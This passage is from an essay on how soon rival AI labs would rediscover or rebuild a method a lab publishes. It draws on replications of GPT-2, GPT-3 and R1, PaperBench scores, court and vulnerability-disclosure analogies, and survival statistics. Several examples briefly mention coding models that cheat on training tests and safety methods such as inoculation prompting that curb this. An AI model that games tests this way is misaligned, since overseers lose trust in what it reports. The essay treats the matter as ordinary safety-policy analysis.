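Reasoning models give a wider range. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, but Epoch AI's author has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, Anthropic probably had most of the pieces already and needed to know only that they were worth combining. The rumor is weak evidence, but two weeks is believable for a lab in that position, and it would mean that keeping the recipe secret gave OpenAI almost no protection from Anthropic.

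### Copies of GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper but withheld the largest version, saying that people might misuse it. About six months later, in August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the same size. They had collected similar training text, adapted the code of another public language model, and used roughly $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November.

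The next copy would have been easier. In September 2019 the chip company NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, code for training large language models. Gokaslan later said that with that code and enough money, a high school student could train a model like GPT-2. R for a given method gets shorter as other people release tools that make it easier to rebuild.

GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger, and copying it took longer. OpenAI published the paper in May 2020 without the weights or the training code. In the next two years other organizations trained at least nine language models on a comparable scale, but most built their own designs rather than copying OpenAI's. Geoffrey Irving, who was by then at DeepMind, recalls that DeepMind had already started scaling up language models before GPT-3, and that GPT-3 added to the internal push to do so. The first close copy that outside researchers could obtain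 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022.

The technical work took much less time than those two years. Meta's project lasted 78 days, 33 of them for training, and the model was finished about four months before Meta published it. The team had Megatron-LM to build on, but hardware failures still forced it to restart training by hand at least 35 times. A developer estimating R needs the calendar time from disclosure to a working copy, including any months a rival spends ignoring the method. But a rival eager to start will take much closer to 78 days than to two years.

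Money was the bigger obstacle for everyone else. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that formed to copy GPT-3, had capable engineers, published code and plenty of motivation. But the model it trained was about a ninth of GPT-3's size, and it used chips that a cloud company lent it for free. The open project BLOOM reached GPT-3's size with €3 million worth of computing from French research agencies.

### Copies of R1

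DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with its weights and a detailed paper, but without the training code or data. Outsiders immediately began rebuilding the method, with very different goals.

| Project | Time after R1 | Size of model | What it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 4 days | 3 billion parameters | The same kind of learning, on one number game |
| DAPO | About 2 months | 32 billion | DeepSeek's own result for a model of that size on a math contest |
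| Open-R1 | About 4 months | 7 billion | A small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers |

R1 itself has 671 billion parameters, so none of these is a full-scale match.

TinyZero, by researchers at Berkeley, taught a small model to combine given numbers to reach a target sum. Training cost less than $30, and the model learned to check its work and try again, as DeepSeek's had. The result confirmed that the central idea was sound and easy to try. But the model couldn't reason about anything else, so it would be misleading to say that TinyZero "reproduced R1 for $30."

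DAPO, a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, comes closest to measuring how much DeepSeek's paper left out. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47% on a set of hard contest problems after using reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. The DAPO team applied the published algorithm to the same base model and got 30%, then reached 50% after working out several improvements of its own. Matching DeepSeek's result took this well-funded team about two months.

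Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started Open-R1 to rebuild the missing data and code. By late May it had completed the first of three planned stages, which copied one of DeepSeek's small models by training on answers from R1. That stage required R1's weights.

For a lab with little money, the released weights were more useful than the published method. DeepSeek had trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model on R1's answers, and Epoch AI lists the resulting model's score on those contest problems as 72.6%, close to R1's 79.8%. Reinforcement learning from scratch had reached only 47–50% at that size. A developer that publishes a method and releases a strong model trained with it makes two disclosures, and some readers gain more from the model.

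Companies able to work at full scale soon released comparable models. Lambert dates Alibaba's Qwen3 family to April 2025, about three months after R1. But Alibaba had already shown its own reasoning model in November 2024, so we can't use Qwen3 to measure how long a rebuild from DeepSeek's paper would have taken.

### Testing agents on published papers

Unlike these one-off cases, PaperBench is a controlled test of whether an AI agent can rebuild published work. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI chose 20 prominent machine learning papers from 2024. The agent gets a paper with clarifications and can search the internet, but it must write all the code itself and may not look at the original code. The testers then run its program on a fresh machine, so that it can't simply type in the published numbers.

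PaperBench divides the 20 papers into 8,316 small requirements, developed with their original authors. Each requirement concerns whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match. A language model judges each one, and the agent's score is the weighted share it passes, so partial credit is a large part of any score.

The best agent in the main 2025 experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 reached 24.4% with a setup that prevented it from stopping early. When the testers graded o1 only on whether its code looked right, it scored 43.4%, so writing a plausible version was much easier than getting the result.

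Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning also tried to replicate some of the papers. On three papers, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. Starace and colleagues estimate that a full replication takes an expert at least several days. Since skilled people were less than halfway after 48 hours, even with clarifications from the papers' authors, one person would probably need weeks for some of these papers, though a lab could assign a whole team.

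Agents' published scores have improved since, but not dramatically. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents share detailed notes on what they have tried. It averaged 33.7% with the Chinese model GLM-5, at about $12 per paper. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool, averaged 29.5%, but it scored 57% on one paper and 1.5% on another, so a developer can't assume that agents would score near the average when rebuilding its method.

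The 2026 scores aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025, because a different model graded them and the agents had more time. They also predate GPT-6 Astra. On a related test called PaperBenchX, GPT-6 Astra did best of the models tested and fully reproduced 13 of 93 papers, or 14%, according to 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 14% isn't directly comparable with the 33.7%, because it counts only complete reproductions and the report discusses fields such as electromagnetic simulation rather than machine learning. Still, 13 papers is strikingly few for a model from the company that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A simulation has no equivalent of Lean to confirm each step, and a number can match the paper's for the wrong reason.

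Low scores on these tests are weak evidence that a rival lab would be slow to rebuild a method. Its engineers can correct an agent that goes wrong, and they only need the method to work in their own models, not to reproduce every result in the original paper.

### What a method is worth without computing power

A rival can rebuild a method perfectly and gain little if it can't afford to use it on a large model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much of a model's performance comes from computing power and how much from technique. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their model has this form:

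log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term reflects techniques that spread through the whole field, the developer term reflects what one company consistently does better than others, and the remainder reflects whatever is peculiar to one model. With a coefficient of 0.79, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. A technique that doubled what a lab got from its compute would raise the same score to only 56%.

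At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance differences. The top model at the end of the period used about 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start, while techniques shared across the field made training only about 7.5 times as efficient.

Among smaller models, by contrast, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same performance. The compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell about 50-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute the drop about equally to proprietary and shared techniques. The frontier result may somewhat reassure a developer worried about being overtaken by a lab with a tenth of its chips, but the results for smaller models matter more to one worried about cheap, capable models becoming widely available.

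There are reasons to treat the 80–90% figure with caution. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, which leaves out most of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Their data also end just as those models were spreading. Using 5,000 times the compute also takes a lot of engineering know-how, which the calculation includes in the effect of compute. In the other direction, some of the "secret sauce" is not a secret method, because the developer term includes better data and the use of stronger models as teachers.

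Epoch AI also doubts that copying lets poorer labs catch up. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and adopting the same method would leave that gap unchanged. This is right about who wins, but a developer calculating leakage starts with a method its rivals lack. If the method doubles the value of its compute, a lab with a tenth as much compute is effectively 20-fold behind until disclosure brings the gap back to tenfold.

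Compute affects R as well. Epoch AI points out that a lab which understood a rival's innovations on the day of release might still need three months for a new training run. This delay applies to methods that change pretraining. Many safety methods, including RLHF and inoculation prompting, are applied after pretraining and need much less compute. To use them, a rival mainly needs a good model, which it may be able to download.

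### Why the open-weight lag is a different number

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by counting from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on the same index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

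Estimates of the lag vary by measure. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason for the difference is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the tests they can see.

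These figures measure how long a company takes to reach the same overall score by any means, including more compute, its own inventions and training on a closed model's answers. They shouldn't be used as R because they don't show when the company acquired any particular method. They are also counted from the date a closed model goes on sale, and its developer may not have published its methods by then, or ever. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

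The lag can grow even when no developer slows down. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. After another 29 days the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

R1 shows how far apart the two quantities can be. It came out 130 days after the first version of o1, which is its lag by Raschka's method. In that time DeepSeek had to work out an unpublished method, train a large model with it and decide to give the model away. After DeepSeek published its own method, the Berkeley researchers had the basic technique working in a small model by the end of the week.

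## Estimating the gap before publishing

A lab can roughly estimate the reimplementation time from public cases like these. The rediscovery time is harder to estimate because the lab has to predict what its rivals would do if it didn't publish, and their research is secret too. US officials make similar predictions when they decide whether to keep a software flaw secret, as do judges when they decide how long to bar a company from using a stolen trade secret.

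### How officials decide whether to keep a flaw

The US government collects zero-days so that its hackers can use them against foreign targets. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) explains that the National Security Agency considered some of these flaws so dangerous that it wanted to tell the software's makers. In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several agencies weigh these interests and decide together whether to report a flaw or keep it.

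In 2014 Daniel, who then coordinated cybersecurity policy at the White House, published a list of questions for any agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret. Two of them were how likely someone else was to find the flaw and how likely the government was to know if someone else was exploiting it. Under the charter that the White House released in 2017, officials are also supposed to consider how likely adversaries are to discover the flaw or learn about it in some other way. That includes leaks and purchases as well as independent discovery, and a lab's estimate of the rediscovery time should include them too.

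Neither document gives a formula. Officials presumably rely on technical staff who know how hard the flaw was to find, and on intelligence about what other hackers are using. The deliberations are classified, so outsiders can't check how accurate the estimates are. A lab knows how hard its own method was to find, but it usually can't see what a rival is doing in training.

Under the charter, when officials decide to keep a flaw secret, they review that decision every year. Healey and Daniel argue that the process has to change because AI is about to uncover a very large number of flaws. Annual reviews are one likely weak point. If others would take two months on average to find a flaw, the chance that none of them finds it before the next review is well under 1%.

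### What courts count as a head start

A company whose trade secret has been stolen can ask a court for an injunction ordering the thief to stop using it. Some courts limit the order to the length of the "head start" the thief gained over honest competitors.

The best-known case concerns a tape recorder that 3M's Mincom division spent four years developing to record the timing of signals unusually accurately. In May 1962 the head of the program left and helped found Winston Research, which hired many of his former technicians and finished an equally accurate machine in about 14 months. In *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a two-year ban on Winston's use of 3M's specifications, although 3M had wanted a permanent ban and Winston had wanted none. The judges reasoned that the ban should last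 about as long as an honest competitor would need to build such a machine once 3M's own sales had made the details public.

3M offered its own four years as evidence of how long that would be. The judges thought Winston's 14 months was "a fair measure". They assumed the trial court had added time because outsiders would first have to work out how 3M's machine was built, and because Winston had delayed 3M by hiring its staff. Both figures are imperfect, because the four years included all of 3M's dead ends and the 14 months came from a team that had already built most of the machine once. The court counted from public disclosure, so it was estimating the reimplementation time.

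The court also heard expert testimony that any technician asked for such accuracy would have taken 3M's general approach of making the rotating parts lighter so the motor could correct its speed faster. The court therefore protected only the detailed specifications, which 3M had found through long trial and error. A lab can make the same distinction, because rivals may be weeks from a method's central idea but a year from the settings that make it work.

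A later case comes closer to measuring the rediscovery time. A manager at the ski maker K-2 joined its competitor Head and disclosed manufacturing secrets. In *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co., Inc* (1974), the Ninth Circuit held that a ban on using the secrets should last as long as Head would have needed to develop its ski "either by reverse engineering or by independent development". K-2 had claimed 12 secrets and proved two. The trial court, relying on a special master it had appointed to hear the evidence and report back, set a period of one year for one secret and two years for the other. By then, a temporary order had already kept Head from using the secrets for 27 months, longer than either period.

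In a 2025 ruling, the Federal Circuit ended the head start when competitors could have worked out the secret from the product, even if none had yet done so (Crouch, 2025, *Federal Circuit on Trade Secret Remedies in AMS-OSRAM v. Renesas*). WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) quotes the court's view that working it out would have taken "roughly a week" once the product was public. A lab instead needs to know when a rival *would* have found its method, which may be much later. For example, most labs could have built an RLHF system years before they did.

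Courts sometimes treat other companies' failures as evidence about whether a rival could develop a product independently. Akin Gump's *District Court Permanent Injunction Includes the Reassignment of Patent Applications* describes defendants who asked for the injunction to be limited to three and a half years. The judge refused because no company had developed a competing product and the defendants had no evidence that anyone could do so independently. Such failures are stronger evidence when more companies have seriously tried.

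Judges rarely make these estimates. *An Empirical Analysis of Permanent Injunction Life in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (Oswald, 2024) examined federal trial court cases from 2009 to 2022 and found that most injunctions had no time limit. Just over 20% had one, and those limits averaged a little under two and a half years. In most cases the parties didn't ask the judge to be more specific. The average is a poor guide to how long independent development takes, because it comes from the minority of cases in which a court set a period. Courts usually skip the estimate even though they can order both sides to hand over documents and answer questions, a power that a lab doesn't have over its rivals.

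### What a lab can find out

The easiest method is to look at similar past cases. For each one, the lab needs to know when one group had a method working and when another group reached it without help. Public history is biased towards cases with a known second discoverer, and in AI the groups have usually been in contact. The estimate also depends heavily on which cases the lab picks, since it can get a short one by citing inoculation prompting or a long one by citing the 14 months or more between Q* and DeepSeek's R1. The lab should therefore choose its cases before looking at the intervals, based on whether the underlying failure was visible in everyone's models and whether finding the method took unusual tools.

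The lab can also look for signs of a rival's work in papers, job advertisements and conference talks. In the earlier example, the rival had an 80% chance of working along the same lines, with an average wait of two months, and a 20% chance of looking elsewhere, with an average wait of 24 months. The expected gap was 5.6 months. Suppose the lab thinks 60% of rivals working on the problem would advertise for a specialist in it, compared with 20% of the others. If the rival advertises, the chance that it is looking elsewhere falls to about 8%, and the expected gap falls to 2.9 months. If no advertisement appears, the chance rises to 33% and the gap to 8.5 months.

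The estimate's main weakness is that the 60% and the 20% are guesses. A lab close to a valuable result may also stop talking about it, so silence can be a sign of progress. Job interviews could provide evidence, but a lab that asks a rival's former staff about unpublished work risks a lawsuit like the one 3M brought against Winston.

Outside forecasters can help estimate when someone will take up the problem, but they need a question that can later be settled, such as when another group will publish a way to halve cheating on a named test without making the model less capable. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy, since structural biologists greatly overestimated their chance of being scooped. The lab should check how well its forecasters have done before, but their forecasts concern what would happen if the lab stayed silent, so nobody can score them once it publishes. It can measure their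 accuracy only by asking about results that it is keeping secret anyway.

The most direct method is to give people the problem without the answer. The lab could recruit academics under a confidentiality agreement, or use employees who haven't heard about the method. Suppose eight small teams try for a month and two succeed. A similar team at a rival would then need about three and a half months on average once it started. If all eight fail, a rival might still find the method quickly. Even if each team had a 31% chance of success, all eight would fail about one time in 20.

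AI agents make it easier to run many more attempts to rediscover a method. If 100 attempts all fail, the success rate per attempt is probably below 3%. But at a rate of 3%, a rival that made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The rival may also have a better model, and repeated runs of one model are weaker evidence than independent attempts because they share the model's blind spots.

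This test doesn't measure the time before a rival starts on the problem. The lab can estimate that time from forecasts and public signs, then add the test's estimate of how long the rival will need to finish.

### A log of withheld results

A lab's own record of results it kept secret is better evidence than most public history, because rivals couldn't have read those results and stopped searching. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues propose a scheme that would create such a record in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. Under "responsive release", researchers write up a risky finding, add a secure timestamp and store the paper in an encrypted private archive. They publish it when another team publishes something similar enough, and may also choose to publish after a set time. The scheme lets them prove they had the result first. Robert Hooke did much the same in the seventeenth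 century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram.

In an invented log of ten results, other groups publish five, at 2, 3, 3, 5 and 8 months after the lab discovered them. The lab releases two itself, at 4 and 6 months, before anyone else publishes them. The other three are still unpublished when the lab checks 12 months after each discovery.

Averaging the five known waits gives 4.2 months, which is far too short because it leaves out the three unpublished results. Those have already gone 12 months without another group publishing them, longer than any of the five known waits. Even if other groups published all three the next day, the average of the eight waits would be 7.1 months.

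Nor should the lab ignore the two results it released. Nobody else had published the first after 4 months or the second after 6, which is evidence that rediscovery isn't always quick. Statisticians call such incomplete waits "censored". With a constant rediscovery rate, the lab can use them by dividing the total time during which somebody else could have published by the number of times somebody did:

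- The five results that others published contribute 2 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 8 = 21 months.
- The two that the lab released contribute 4 + 6 = 10 months.
- The three still unpublished contribute 3 × 12 = 36 months.

That makes 5 rediscoveries in 67 months, or a mean wait of 13.4 months, more than three times the naive average.

The lab can also estimate the median without assuming a constant rate by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. The method goes through the rediscoveries in order. At each one, it multiplies the share of results not yet rediscovered by the fraction that were not rediscovered that month.

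| Month | Results still at risk | Published by others that month | Share still undiscovered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 44% |

Only six results are at risk in month 5, because the lab released one in month 4. One of the six is then rediscovered, so the share falls to 70% × 5/6, or 58%. It first drops below half in month 8, which makes the median 8 months. A constant rate with a mean of 13.4 months would give a median of 9.3, so the two methods roughly agree.

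Both calculations assume that the two results the lab released were no more likely than the others to be found soon. If the lab released them because it had heard that a rival was close, that assumption is wrong. In the extreme case, where rivals would have published both the next day, the mean wait falls to 9.6 months and the median to 5. If nobody would have published either within the 12 months, the mean rises to 16.2. The lab should therefore record why it released each result.

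The log also records when somebody published, but the lab wants to know when a particular rival would have the method. A rival that learns of it from a third group's paper has to rebuild it, just as it would from the lab's own paper. If that were the rival's only route, the rebuilding time would cancel out and the expected gap would be the full 13.4 months. But a secretive rival might discover the method independently without publishing it. If that would take 24 months on average, and rebuilding a disclosed version would take one month, the expected gap falls to 8.2 months.

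Wasil and colleagues admit that deciding whether another group's paper is similar enough to count as the same result is subjective. For estimating leakage, the test should be whether that paper would give a rival the same capability, even if the technique is different. The next result may also differ from those ten. Labs tend to withhold what they think is most valuable, which may be what rivals are looking for hardest.

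### When time passes and nobody publishes

Suppose the three unpublished results remain unpublished for another six months. The log would then still have 5 rediscoveries, but in 85 months, and the mean wait would rise from 13.4 months to 17. The estimate rises a little with each month without a rediscovery and falls when a new one occurs.

How much a lab can learn from hearing of no rediscovery of a single method depends on whether it would have noticed one. In the example of the rival that is probably fast but might be slow, knowing for certain that the rival still lacked the method after six months raised the expected gap from 5.6 months to 18.6 months.

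A real lab can't be so certain, so suppose it would hear about only half of its rival's discoveries. After six months of silence, the chance of the slow case is 30%, and the chance that the rival already has the method and has kept quiet is 67%. The expected gap is 6.1 months, almost unchanged from the start. The silence makes the method look harder to find, but the growing chance that the rival secretly has it nearly cancels that effect.

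This is why Daniel's question about whether the government would know is important. A lab that can't say how it would learn of a rediscovery shouldn't conclude much from not having heard of one. Silence is informative if rivals publish nearly everything on the topic, but less so if they have just stopped publishing or are about to get a much better model.

The lab should decide in advance when to review its estimate. An annual review, as in the equities process, might suit a method that the lab expects rivals to take several years to find. If rivals could find the method within months, the lab would do better to review the estimate monthly, and also whenever a major new model comes out or a closely related paper appears.

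### Reporting a range

Five rediscoveries is a small sample, and another lab with the same true rate could easily have recorded three or eight. A standard calculation gives a 90% range for the mean wait of roughly 6 to 34 months. If the true mean were 34 months, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing five or more rediscoveries in 67 months, and if it were 6 months, there would be about the same chance of seeing five or fewer.

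The range is lopsided, extending about 7 months below the central estimate of 13.4 months and more than 20 above it. If the capability is worth $5 million a month to the rival and a third party's paper is the rival's only other route to it, marginal leakage is about $67 million, with a range from $32 million to $170 million. Someone who sees only the $67 million can't tell how little evidence supports it.

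That range still assumes a constant rate. Without that assumption, the log gives only a minimum for the average wait. Adding up the share of results still undiscovered over the first 12 months puts that minimum at 7.8 months. The actual average depends on the 44% still undiscovered after 12 months. If others found all of them immediately after that, the average would stay at 7.8 months. If nobody ever found them and the methods stayed useful for five years, the average useful time before rediscovery would be 28.8 months. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from results with too short a record in the log.

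A useful report to decision-makers would give the chance that the rival already has the method, a range for how long the rival would otherwise take to find it, the resulting expected gap, and the chance of a very long wait. "Probably within three months, but with a one in five chance of more than two years" is more useful than "about six months", because the decision may depend on the chance of a long wait.

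The report should name the assumption that would change the answer most. In the log, this might be whether the lab released its two results because rivals were close. The 90% range accounts only for chance error in a small sample, so it would be unreliable if the ten old results were a poor match for the new method or if AI agents had since sped up the whole field.

### Biased estimates and revealing questions

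An answer tends to look obvious once people know it. Researchers who spent a year finding a method may sincerely believe that any competent lab would find it in a month. The testimony in the Winston case may be an example. After 3M had shown that lighter rotating parts worked, experts testified that anyone asked for such accuracy would have used them. But earlier machines had used a flywheel, which adds rotating weight. The experts could still have been right, since perhaps nobody had needed that accuracy before.

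Before a project begins, a lab's researchers can reduce hindsight bias by writing down how long they think another group would need to solve the problem. They can also record failed attempts, which are easy to forget once something works. People who know the problem but not the solution can then make a separate estimate.

The people making the estimate often want a particular answer. Researchers who hope to publish have a reason to think rivals are close, because the sooner rivals would find the method themselves, the less the lab appears to lose by publishing it, while executives who want to protect a product have a reason to think nobody else is near. In court, each side argues for its own figure, and a judge who gains nothing from either figure decides. A lab could copy this by having supporters and opponents of publication write separate estimates and letting someone outside both teams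 decide. It could also score everyone's past estimates against its log.

Wasil and colleagues propose a review board with at least one member each from a lab's technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would include people who won't be credited on the paper. But Wasil and colleagues warn that members might fear retaliation for opposing a release that the lab's leaders wanted.

Asking outsiders carries a different risk, because the question can give away the method. The question "How soon will someone try asking for the bad behavior during training?" contains the whole idea of inoculation prompting. Even a vaguer question can reveal that the lab thinks a problem is solvable, which might speed up a rival as much as an announcement would.

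The lab should therefore ask about the failure it wants to fix without revealing its solution. It can mix the real question with several others of the same kind, including problems it hasn't solved, so that nobody can tell which one matters. If it uses AI agents, it should run them on its own systems, because sending the problem to a competitor's model may reveal what the lab is working on.

It should also ask as few people as it can. Suppose each person has a 99.5% chance of keeping the secret, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is about 10% with 20 people, 39% with 100 and 92% with 500. (Wasil and colleagues, who use this example, give 60% for 100 people, but that is the chance that the secret stays safe.)

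### What publication policies leave out

Wasil and colleagues also reviewed how AI labs handled publication around the time of GPT-4's release in 2023. Anthropic had written that it rarely published capabilities research, to avoid speeding up AI progress. OpenAI had left GPT-4's size and training method out of its report, citing competition and safety. Conjecture classed information as secret, private or public, and told employees only what they needed for their work. A DeepMind committee met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. As the review describes them, none of these practices included an estimate of how soon someone else would reach the same result.

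Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to weigh independent discovery, but not the chance that another group will soon publish. A lab following this rule couldn't use the invented log as it stands, because every rediscovery in it is another group's publication. The lab would need to estimate how quickly its rivals would find the method privately, which is the hardest part for it to observe.

Wasil and colleagues offer labs a questionnaire for researchers to fill in before any major release. It covers the effect on the race between labs, the public's reaction, the benefit to incautious developers, and alternatives such as sharing only with selected safety researchers. They warn that researchers may treat such forms as a formality, or use them to justify a decision they have already made.

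No item directly addresses how soon others would find the result. In the closest one, researchers imagine that another group released the work and that their own lab didn't have it, then consider whether the release would make it easier for their lab to build very powerful AI or pressure it to move faster. This is a clever way to judge a method's value to a rival, because researchers know their own lab's needs far better than those of other labs. But it covers only gross leakage, since it leaves out whether the lab would soon have found the method itself.

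Researchers could also ask how long they would have taken to find the method if another group had kept it secret. They should answer for their own lab as it was before the project started, for a similar rival, and for a rival with fewer people or weaker models. They have some evidence, including how long the problem went unstudied before anyone at the lab took it up and how many attempts failed after that.

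## What a short gap does and does not justify

Suppose a lab's best estimate is that its rivals would find a method within about two months. Publishing the method would then leak little, but it would also achieve little, because the rivals would soon have had its safety benefit anyway. Someone at the lab will probably argue that it may as well publish since rivals would find the method regardless, but the short gap alone doesn't justify publishing.

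### The net value of sharing

A developer can compare the two effects with one formula:

net value = (safety benefit per month × chance of adoption × safety gap) − (capability cost per month × capability gap)

The safety gap is how much sooner the rival uses the method to make its models safer, and the capability gap is how much sooner it uses the method to make them more powerful. Only the safety half includes the chance of adoption, because a rival needs no persuading to use something that improves its product. Benefit and harm have to be in the same unit, such as a change in the risk of a serious accident.

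Take a safety benefit of 3 a month, a 0.5 chance of adoption and a capability cost of 1 a month.

| Safety gap (months) | Capability gap (months) | Benefit | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| 36 | 36 | 54 | 36 | +18 |
| 10 | 2 | 15 | 2 | +13 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 10 | −7 |

When the gaps are equal, each month brings 1.5 units of benefit and 1 unit of harm, so sharing is worthwhile whether the gap is one month or three years. If the chance of adoption were 0.25, each month would bring only 0.75 units of benefit, and sharing would do net harm however long the gap was. The length of the gap changes how much is at stake but not whether the lab should share. If a lab is mainly unsure whether rivals would use the method for safety, it could therefore spend months refining its estimate of the gap without getting any closer to a decision.

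Some effects of publishing don't depend on the gap, and these matter more when the gap is short. Writing a good paper takes researchers away from other work. If the lost work is worth 2 units, equal gaps favor publishing only when they are longer than four months. But publication also lets outsiders find mistakes and helps newcomers learn the field, even if every rival already has the method. A short gap justifies ignoring the leak when the lab has other good reasons to publish.

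### Which use would rivals find first?

The two gaps can differ because a rival looks hardest for what it can sell. Suppose that without disclosure it would take 3 months on average to find a method's profitable use and 24 to find its safe use. With disclosure, it could start using the method for either purpose after a month. The expected capability gap is then 2.15 months and the expected safety gap is 23.0, for a net value of about +32. "They would have found it anyway" is a good argument for publishing here, because the rival would soon have found the profitable use but not the safe one.

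A rival that would have ignored the safe use for two years might not adopt it even if it were shared. If the rival would take a year to install it after disclosure, the safety gap falls to 14.6 months, but sharing is still worthwhile if the chance of adoption is above about 5%. The rival's lack of interest greatly reduces the benefit of sharing without changing the conclusion, provided the capability gap is short.

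Rivals are likely to find a method's profitable use before its safety use when the capability increases sales or scores on popular benchmarks and the safety problem is rare, hard to measure or mostly harmful to people who aren't customers. A method for detecting deception might be an example if it also helped engineers train models faster.

The order can also be reversed. Rivals might soon stop their coding models from cheating by discarding flawed training examples. Inoculation prompting would then mainly let them use those examples. This resembles the case with a net value of −7, and a lab that considered only how soon rivals would fix the cheating would miss it.

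Some methods have a commercial use and a safety use that a rival can't easily separate. The training that made InstructGPT more useful also made it more truthful. A rival that copied that training for profit would probably have gained some of the safety benefit whether or not it cared about safety, so the two gaps would be about equal and the chance of adoption close to 1.

### Should safety researchers publish less?

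In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) argues that safety researchers should keep nearly all of their technical work private. Leake's reason is that insights into how models work also help the people trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, who outnumber those trying to make it safe and have far more money. Leake therefore wants researchers to publish only work that helps safety more than it helps capabilities, and thinks such work is very rare.

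Leake also rejects two common defenses of publishing. The first is that the idea is already public, but Leake argues that drawing attention to it can still speed up its use. The second is that any one paper has little effect, and Leake replies that a small step in the wrong direction is still a step in the wrong direction. If the two gaps are equal, the formula supports that reply, since sharing that does harm over ten months also does harm over one. But Leake's conclusion depends on assuming that nearly every disclosure does more harm than good per month, which is much harder to establish.

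One reply to the post pointed out that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally good at finding capabilities, even moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would speed it up by less than 10%, whereas ending publication might slow safety research by half. The estimate of half is a guess, and the dispute over human feedback shows how hard it is to settle whether the two groups are equally good.

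Other people argue that someone else would soon have made most capability advances, while safety advances depend much more on the few people working on them. If ten times as many people search for the capability and find it ten times as fast, the gaps might be 2 months for capability and 20 months for safety. With the numbers used above, the net value would be +28.

This argument is convincing for capabilities that everyone is looking for, but less so for an unexpected side effect of safety research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes a related point about unusual research. He argues that it is less likely than mainstream research to speed up AI, but that if it does, it may do so by more, because nobody else was about to have the same idea.

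Evidence is mixed on how much interpretability research has improved language models. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concerns Hungry Hungry Hippos, a language model design whose inventors drew on earlier interpretability work. A commenter there knew of several designs said to draw on such work, but of none that had improved the best models of the time. By contrast, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* attributes numerous fundamental improvements to close study of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate words to one another. It counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, which partly explains the difference.

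The commenter also warned that a single important advance could matter a great deal. Suppose 49 out of 50 findings leak nothing and the other one does 50 units of harm a month. The average is 1 unit a month, as in the table. But a lab would have a 67% chance of publishing 20 findings in a row without any harm, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the next paper is safe.

### Time that extra researchers can't replace

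Soares has a deeper objection to trading safety progress against capability progress. Suppose making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can work on 900 of those in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would leave all four long projects unfinished when it arrives. Completing the other 900 person-years wouldn't make up for that.

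If Soares is right, a lab can't value every month of safety progress equally. A method that helps with work that many people can share may have almost no benefit if the long projects decide the outcome. Soares thinks that studying the behavior of current models is mostly work that can be shared, while developing new concepts for thinking about minds takes years of unbroken work. For that reason, he is more tolerant of capability side effects from conceptual research.

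The objection is strongest against research that speeds up AI as a whole. Sharing one technique might bring AGI forward by only a few days, which wouldn't matter in Soares's example because the long projects have a year to spare. But nobody knows the real margin. If the time available is equally likely to be anything from five years too little to five years more than needed, losing three days has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of turning success into failure. Someone who expects failure to kill everyone would consider that a very large risk for one paper to add. The same reasoning applies to a paper that gets one of the long projects finished three days sooner.

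### Do labs already publish too little?

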